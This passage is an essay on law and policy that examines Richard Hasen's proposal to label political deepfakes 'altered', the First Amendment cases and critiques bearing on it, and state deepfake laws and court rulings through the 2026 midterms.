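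The justices in *Alvarez* had similar fears. Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, refused to exclude lies as a category from First Amendment protection and said the usual remedy for a lie is to answer it. Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test but also voted against the law. He thought political lies were more likely than others to change what people do, but that prosecuting them was especially dangerous because a prosecution could itself swing an election. Even Samuel Alito, who would have upheld the law on medals, warned in his dissent against making the state the judge of truth on matters of public concern. No opinion had a majority, and the case wasn't about a campaign. Still, every justice joined an opinion that expressed such doubts, so bans on campaign lies about candidates or issues are hard to defend.

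Hasen treats false election speech, meaning lies about the mechanics of voting, differently. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ban on political clothing at polling places, but said in a footnote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Hasen concludes that a state may punish someone who posts that Democrats vote on Wednesday when the election is on Tuesday, and may probably make large platforms remove the post. No official has to exercise judgment about the date. He would be more cautious about statements that mislead without being false, such as a flyer in University of Wisconsin dormitories that told students to vote "at the polling place of your choice".

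A footnote in a case about clothing is a weak basis for a rule about the internet, and Hasen acknowledges that *Mansky* did not address platforms. His distinction is still a good one, because anyone can look up the date of an election. The remaining dispute is about whom the ban should cover. In *Cheap Speech* (2022), Hasen would apply it to anyone who makes such a statement on television, in a newspaper, online or in a messaging app. The law professor Guy-Uriel Charles, in a 2022 symposium on the book at the law blog Balkinization, thought this much too broad and would apply it only to officials, candidates, parties and the like.

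### The labeling proposal

A deepfake of a candidate is usually false campaign speech, so on this reasoning the government can't easily ban it. Hasen instead proposed a truth-in-labeling law. It would require social media platforms and other websites with many users to use the "best reasonably available technology" to find altered audio and video and label it "altered". The people who make or post the clips would not have this duty. Regulators, perhaps at the Federal Trade Commission, would work out what the standard requires, considering the tools' cost and effectiveness, and would exempt routine edits such as cropping and color correction. Hasen admitted that the technology could not yet catch the most sophisticated deepfakes.

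The software might not have to catch every fake. If platforms in the invented example labeled 60 of the 90 fakes, 90 genuine clips and 30 fakes would remain unlabeled. Viewers would pay 7.5 cents for each unlabeled clip, and every newsroom would survive. This works only if people trust the labels and the software rarely marks a genuine clip as altered.

Hasen chose the label "altered" because he thinks "manipulated" is pejorative, and a government that attaches a pejorative label to political speech invites a constitutional challenge. He cites *Cook v. Gralike* (2001), in which the Supreme Court rejected a plan to print on ballots that a candidate had "disregarded" voters' instructions on term limits. The comparison is loose because ballots are official documents, but using a neutral word has no drawback. It also removes the need for a satire exemption, since parodies and smears would get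 the same label and nobody would have to decide which is which. Most parodies still work when viewers know the video is altered.

Hasen suggests that deepfakes will be easier to deal with than ordinary lies once the technology is in place, because experts can compare the original with the version online. They can do this with a doctored recording, but a scene generated entirely by AI has no original, so its label may depend on a software estimate.

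The version in the book is narrower. *Who Pays for Cheap Speech?* (Franks, 2022) quotes it as covering altered media "of political candidates and elected officials". It would not cover a fake video of a poll worker destroying ballots, although such a video could do at least as much harm to an election.

### Can the government compel a label?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Hasen relies on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised contingency fees to disclose that clients might still owe certain costs. The Court applied a lenient test because the disclosure was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerned a commercial service.

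In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), however, the Court ruled against a California law that required crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to tell clients about publicly funded services, including abortion. The Court held that the state was compelling speech on a controversial topic and could have spread the information itself. But it also reaffirmed that governments may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Hasen thinks his label is like the Ohio lawyers' notice, because whether content has been altered is a factual question and platforms are businesses.

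Charles (2020), in *Motivated Reasoning, Post-Truth, and Election Law*, a reply in the same journal issue, did not find this credible. He argued that faked video about politics is core political speech, and that commercial speech loses its commercial character when it is bound up with fully protected speech. Charles's argument is stronger, because the Ohio lawyers had to describe their own fees, whereas a platform would have to comment on a stranger's political message. Hasen is probably right that a label has a better chance in court than a ban, but that does not make the chance a good one.

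California had already passed AB 730 (2019), which was closer to a ban. The law followed a video that had been crudely edited, without AI, to make Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, look drunk.

| | Hasen's 2020 proposal | AB 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large platforms and websites | Anyone who distributes the clip |
| What it covers | Altered audio and video | Deceptive media of a candidate, spread with actual malice and intent to harm the candidate or deceive voters |
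| When it applies | At all times | Within 60 days of an election |
| Label | "Altered" | "Manipulated", which makes the clip lawful |
| Exemptions | Minor technical edits | News media, satire and parody |
| What happens to the clip | It stays up unless the platform removes it | A court can block it and award damages |

Hasen objects that California's AB 730 leaves courts to decide what counts as parody and who meant to deceive, and that an injunction may be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech in advance. These are serious problems, but AB 730 has one advantage over his proposed law. It puts the duty on the person who spreads the fake, so it doesn't depend on detection software.

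### Disclosure and microtargeting

Labels describe a message's content, but voters may also want to know who paid for it. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, a Facebook page called Dry Alabama seemed to be the work of Baptists who wanted to ban alcohol and elect the Republican, Roy Moore. Progressives who supported his opponent had made it to put moderate Republicans off Moore. Federal law probably did not require them to disclose their role, because the page did not expressly tell people how to vote.

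Hasen would require anyone who spends more than a set amount on influencing votes through social media to report the sum and its ultimate source. They would also have to certify to the platform, under penalty of perjury, that they had done so. Payments to engineers and consultants would count toward the threshold, and the rule would cover private messages from bots. He wanted the threshold low enough to catch spending on the scale of Russia's Facebook advertising around the 2016 election, which he put at about $100,000. Journalism and people who could show a credible threat of harassment would be exempt.

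The book also proposes a tighter ban on foreign campaign spending, wider use of existing defamation law and better election administration. Another proposal would ban microtargeting, the use of detailed personal data to aim different political ads at small groups of voters. Franks notes that Hasen gives more space to steps platforms could take voluntarily, such as pledging not to let their algorithms favor particular candidates.

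### The critics and his replies

Charles mainly objects to the lemons model. Akerlof's buyers want good cars, but as Charles wrote in Balkinization, many voters want information that suits their party, whether or not it is true. In that case the market has not failed, because it supplies what its customers want. In 2020, Charles had already called "post-truth" a sensationalist name for partisan motivated reasoning, the habit of judging facts by whether they help one's own side. He also quoted the Nyhan article that Hasen had used, but for its findings that relatively few people consumed fake news directly in 2016 and that no credible evidence showed it had changed the result.

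A statistic Hasen himself cites supports Charles. In the Pew data, 93 percent of Democrats who knew a lot about science blamed climate change mostly on humans, compared with 49 percent of those who knew little, but knowledge made no such difference among Republicans. A shortage of reliable information would not explain that pattern.

Hasen had acknowledged that the market will supply false information for as long as people demand it, in a remark quoted in 3:16 AM's review, *Richard L. Hasen, Cheap Speech*. In his reply to the symposium, *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us*, Hasen (2022) accepted that the task is much harder if Charles is right and suggested concentrating on people in the middle who are still open to persuasion. The lemons model fits them better, and they can decide a close election, but with this focus labels would help only part of the audience.

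Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who works on image-based sexual abuse, thought the book's focus on politicians left out most victims. She cited a 2019 report that 96 percent of deepfake videos were pornographic and that all of those depicted women. She argued that laws covering only political deepfakes imply that sexual harm matters less, even though sexual deepfakes help drive women out of public life. Hasen called the point fair and said he had deliberately kept to elections. Her example also shows a limit of his lemons model, in which the harm comes from not knowing what is real. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake, so labeling it "altered" would help her very little.

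Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, looked at the platforms' business model in *A Systems Approach to Cheap Speech* (2022). She argued that platforms constantly adjust their systems to promote whatever keeps people watching and sharing, and outrage does this well. Limits on microtargeting don't change that, and they also miss disinformation that costs little, names no candidate or isn't an advertisement. She wanted platforms to change how they amplify posts, for example by responding differently when something spreads very fast. Hasen largely agreed, but he thought the platforms were so powerful that the disclosures she wanted were unlikely, and that antitrust law might have to come first.

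Volokh, who then held the UCLA chair that Hasen holds now, had "little quarrel" with many of the book's suggestions, but in *Should We Regulate Foreign Speech?* (2022) he objected to its tighter limits on foreigners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive even communist propaganda from abroad. In 2012 it affirmed a ruling in *Bluman v. FEC* that upheld a ban on campaign contributions and express-advocacy spending by most foreign citizens, but that ruling did not decide whether their speech about issues could also be banned. Volokh imagined a Slovene student in Pennsylvania who offers Kamala Harris's campaign a damaging story about Trump. Hasen has argued that opposition research from a foreigner is an illegal contribution, so on his view the campaign would commit a crime by accepting the story. Volokh also asked what principle would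 let Americans keep commenting on other countries' elections if the United States limited foreigners' speech about its own.

Hasen called this attitude "almost blasé" and said Volokh gave too little weight to the interest behind *Bluman* in having Americans choose their own leaders. He admitted there would be hard cases at the margin, but he did not answer the example of the student or the question about other countries.

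Hasen and Volokh also disagreed about whether a state may force platforms to carry politicians. Volokh had tentatively suggested that the law could treat platforms as common carriers, like telephone companies, which must serve all callers whatever they say. Justice Clarence Thomas had raised a similar idea. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted platforms' power to remove users or posts. Hasen argued that government has no more right to tell Twitter which politicians to carry than to tell Fox News or the New York Times.

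*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) favored Hasen's side but did not end the dispute. The Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But Kagan, writing for the majority, treated the selection and ordering of posts in a feed such as Facebook's as expression, much like a newspaper editor's choices, and wrote that a state may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. The majority left open how the laws might apply to other services, such as direct messages. Thomas wrote separately to support the common carrier approach.

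The decision complicates Hasen's own proposal. He compares platforms to newspapers when a state tells them what to carry, but to ordinary businesses when a state tells them what to disclose. If a feed is expression, a required label on a political video looks less like a commercial notice. *Moody* also helps him somewhat, because the majority pointed to *Zauderer* as the test for rules requiring platforms to explain why they removed a post. But a platform that explains its own decision is much closer to the Ohio lawyers than one that must label someone else's speech.

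## How the labeling proposal compares with rulings, tests and elections since 2020

Hasen's 2020 article and 2022 book are still his fullest statements on AI. As of June 2026, UCLA Law's list of his publications has no later article with AI or deepfakes in its title, no revised version of the labeling plan, and no title that refers to the deepfake rulings that began in 2024. His UCLA project published 24 recommendations in 2023, partly for social media companies. In January 2024 he wrote for Politico about what he feared most that year, and in October he wrote for MSNBC about Elon Musk's changes to X, formerly Twitter.

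About 31 states regulate political deepfakes, and at least 28 of them require some disclosure, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Walker (2026) in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. Most of these laws regulate the people who make or spread a fake, whereas Hasen would regulate the platforms that host it. Judges have now considered several of these state laws.

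| Law | Main duty | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (2024) | Nobody may spread deceptive election media; parody needs a label | Blocked for the plaintiffs on free speech and vagueness grounds; on appeal |
| California AB 2655 (2024) | Large platforms must remove some fakes and label others | Blocked for X and Rumble under Section 230; on appeal |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Nobody may recklessly spread deceptive election ads without a disclaimer | Struck down on free speech and vagueness grounds |
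| Montana's 2025 law | Negative AI-made ads need a disclaimer close to an election | Blocked for the challengers while their case continues |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Nobody may spread certain deepfakes in the 90 days before an election | In force while a challenge continues |

### Bans and labels for speakers

The fullest ruling is *Kohls v. Bonta*, which Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued on August 29, 2025. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign ad, sued over a California law, AB 2839. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, later joined the case. The law covered realistic fakes likely to hurt a candidate's chances. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines, which the *Cheap Speech* version of Hasen's plan leaves out. Anyone who received such a fake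 could sue over it. Mendez had already blocked the law provisionally in October 2024, a month before the presidential election.

Hasen had predicted that a state could easily show a compelling interest in regulating political lies but would struggle to show narrow tailoring, and the case went as he predicted. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections but found that California could have relied on existing law, such as defamation, or on fact-checking and public education. He also found California's deepfake law vague, because a fake that offends one voter may please another. When he asked whether the Harris parody was illegal, the state's lawyer took no position.

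The ruling gives some support to Hasen's separate category of false election speech. Mendez suggested that California could write a narrower law against demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, and he cited a 2024 article by Volokh for the distinction. Although this suggestion was not a holding, it supports Hasen better than the footnote about polling-place clothing that he had relied on.

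In Hawaii, Judge Shanlyn Park reached much the same result on January 30, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes her order at length. Act 191 carried criminal penalties, applied from February of each election year until the general election, and required only a "risk" of harm to a candidate or of a change in how people voted. The state's own expert agreed that teaching people to recognize deepfakes would help, but said it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech to save money. The Babylon Bee, a satire site that brought this case too, pointed to Hawaii's existing ban on lies about when and where to vote as a better alternative.

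Both states let speakers comply by adding a label, but courts still ruled against both laws. California's parody label had to be so large that it would often fill the screen, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". Hawaii's label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text, and an edited clip also had to cite its original.

Hasen's label avoids some of these problems. It is one neutral word that the platform adds, so it need not cover the picture, and it applies to parodies and smears alike. Mendez objected that California's labeling rules, even without the size requirement, would single out parodists and candidates when the state could have required labels on deceptive media generally. That objection gives Hasen's proposal some support, but Mendez didn't say that a general requirement would be constitutional.

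On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred Montana from enforcing its law restricting AI-generated political content against Dan Bartel, a former Republican state senator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. The material at issue showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reported that the order cleared ads Bartel and the committee planned to run before the November election.

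Montana's law required disclaimers on negative AI-made ads but not on flattering ones, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The judge objected that the state was favoring one viewpoint. Hasen's proposal would label flattering fakes too, but it covers only audio and video, so it would not have applied to Bartel's pictures.

On February 9, 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. The ban, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), applies to people who know or should know that an item is a deepfake. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court refused because the state legislator who asked for the order had waited 16 months. That reason has little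 to do with free speech and leaves open whether the ban is constitutional.

### Labels from platforms, and Section 230

The case against California's AB 2655 is the closest to Hasen's plan. According to the legislature's digest, the bill required large platforms to block certain deceptive election posts during set periods and to label certain others as inauthentic, fake or false. The judge struck down the labeling duty along with the rest of the law, though news reports concentrated on removal. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), for example, describes a duty to take down candidate deepfakes that users had reported.

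Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025. "No parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted," he said, as quoted in Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post and overrides conflicting state laws. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), dated August 20, prohibited California from enforcing any part of the law against X and Rumble, a video platform. Because Section 230 settled the matter, he didn't rule on the companies' First Amendment claims.

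A court has blocked California's requirement that platforms label deepfakes, but it hasn't decided whether the First Amendment permits such a requirement. The written judgment doesn't discuss labeling separately from removal. California's requirement also differed from Hasen's proposal because its wording included "fake" and "false," which are accusations, and because someone first had to decide whether a post was deceptive. Hasen's label, "altered," doesn't make an accusation or require that decision.

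Section 230 could block a state law that followed Hasen's design more closely. The law's defenders could argue that a label is the platform's own speech, so the state would be regulating the company's conduct, not holding it responsible for a user's post. But the company would break the law only by showing a user's video without a label, so a penalty would come close to punishing it for what it published. Mendez's judgment supports this second view. An appeals court could disagree, but a state that copied Hasen's plan today should expect to lose at first.

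Congress could avoid the problem by writing an exception into its own statute. Hasen had suggested the Federal Trade Commission as a possible regulator, which implies a federal law, but there is little sign of one. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported shortly before August 2026 that neither house had considered regulating AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse. Franks had worried that lawmakers would protect politicians from deepfakes and neglect other victims, but Congress did the opposite when it banned nonconsensual sexual images, including AI forgeries, in 2025.

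A federal version would still have to survive the First Amendment, and *Kohls v. Bonta* counts against Hasen's proposal. California argued that its parody label deserved the more lenient test used for campaign finance disclosures, but Mendez applied strict scrutiny. He cited *NIFLA*, the crisis pregnancy center case that Hasen had tried to distinguish, and *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate subjects such as hate speech. The appeals court held that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels speech that isn't commercial.

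Hasen's argument depends on treating a platform's label as a factual notice from a business. He could reply that "this clip was altered" is more clearly factual than a company's definition of hate speech. This helps his case, but it doesn't make the label commercial speech, which Charles identified in 2020 as the argument's main weakness.

The book's narrower wording may also have made the plan harder to defend. Mendez held that AB 2839 regulated content because it applied to particular topics, such as candidates and elected officials. The 2022 version of the proposal has a similar limit that the 2020 version lacked, so a judge could more easily call it a rule about political speech.

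### Can anyone detect the fakes?

Even a constitutional labeling law would need software that works, and Hasen knew in 2020 that the available tools were not good enough. Much of the recent public testing has been of chatbots, which people now use to check whether a picture is real.

Most chatbots don't look for the digital labels that California now requires in AI-generated images, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, an October analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice (Ahmed 2026). Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Most of the models it asked about an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window said the picture was genuine.

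NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found one better result. Google's Gemini recognized images from Google's own generator in all five tests, even with the watermarks removed, but it did badly on videos from Sora, OpenAI's generator. Five images is a very small sample, but the contrast makes sense because a company can build a hidden signal into its own output and then look for it.

The chatbot tests don't measure how well Facebook or YouTube could find altered video. A chatbot often receives a screenshot or a compressed copy, while a platform receives the uploaded file and can read any data attached to it and run detection software. But the tests do bear on the court rulings. In deciding that California had less restrictive options, Mendez cited expert evidence that Grok, X's chatbot, was already helping to check facts on a large scale. If chatbots often mistake AI images for real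 ones, chatbot fact-checking is a weaker option than he assumed.

California has also tried a different approach, marking AI content when it is made. The Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to developers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. According to Compliance Week, since August 2, 2026 these developers have had to offer the public a detection tool and put machine-readable marks, and in many cases visible ones, on the images, video and audio their systems produce. California is the first state to enforce such rules. The Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found that several platforms still lacked detection tools.

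When a scene is generated entirely by AI, Hasen's experts have no original to compare it with, but a mark added by the generator can still identify it.

A second law, AB 853, comes closer to Hasen's plan. Consumer Reports welcomed it in *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* as a way to help people tell authentic content from AI-generated content. As signed in 2025, it would require large platforms to check uploads for standard data about their origin and show users what they find, starting in January 2027. Platforms would not have to detect fakes that carry no such data, so the duty is much easier to meet than the one Hasen proposes. The Section 230 argument that defeated AB 2655 may threaten this law too.

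Labeling has a gap because people who want to deceive voters can remove the marks or use software that never adds them. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election* (2026), Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu argue that watermarks and origin data cannot reliably identify AI election content at scale and fail where enforcement needs them most. In the invented market from Hasen's lemons argument, labeling 60 of 90 fakes was enough to keep every newsroom open. But if those 60 came from people who never tried to hide what they had made, the 30 unlabeled fakes would include the most dangerous ones. Viewers might trust those 30 more because they had no label.

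### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 presidential election. In the best-known American case, robocalls before the New Hampshire primary in January imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting. Hasen's platform labels would not have helped, because the message went out by telephone.

AI disrupted elections far less than people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta has reasons to report a low figure, and fact-checkers see only some of what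 circulates, but the figure is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's findings.

Hasen's other worry, the liar's dividend, fared better as a prediction. In August 2024 Trump publicly claimed that a genuine photograph of a large crowd greeting Harris at a Detroit airport was an AI fake. He had apparently voiced his doubts about the "Access Hollywood" tape only in private, so this was a bolder use of the tactic. However, the photograph was much easier to verify than a recording of a private conversation would be, because thousands of people had been at the airport and news organizations had filmed the crowd.

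In their abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Huang and Liu call the 2026 midterm campaign the first in which generative AI was a routine means of political persuasion. Party committees aired synthetic videos of opposing candidates, and voters received manipulated mailers. Foreign actors spread AI-generated disinformation through fake broadcast footage.

Some candidates openly posted AI attack ads, which is not the situation Hasen mainly had in mind in 2020. Walker describes a video that Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted on X, in which an AI version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, promised to exploit "as much corruption as possible". When her lawyers told him to stop, he answered with a video of an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". In Texas, a video from Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's campaign showed his opponent at a football game in a shirt that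 read "taxes" instead of "Texas". She filed a criminal complaint, and Patrick's spokesperson called the video "obvious parody". Under Hasen's plan, a platform would label all three videos "altered" without having to decide which were jokes.

Whether a campaign had to disclose its use of AI depended on the state and the date. By the count Walker cites, about 19 states did not regulate political deepfakes. In North Carolina, which has no law against AI in campaign ads, a Democratic challenger sent a Republican state senator a cease-and-desist letter over his use of it. The Texas law applies only within 30 days of an election, and Patrick's opponent argued for counting the 30 days back from the start of early voting. A federal version of Hasen's plan would avoid both problems because it would cover every state at all times.

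None of these cases shows whether the ads changed votes. Campaigns spend most where they expect a close race, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would mostly reveal which races were close. A missing disclosure also doesn't prove that viewers were fooled. Researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see an ad to measure its effect on votes, and show some viewers the same ad with a label to measure the label's effect.

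Hasen's plan also assumes that knowing a clip is fake changes how it affects viewers. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, told Axios that AI attack ads can work even on people who know they are fake. If she is right, Van Orden's video could still hurt Cooke even if the courts upheld a labeling law and every fake carried a label.
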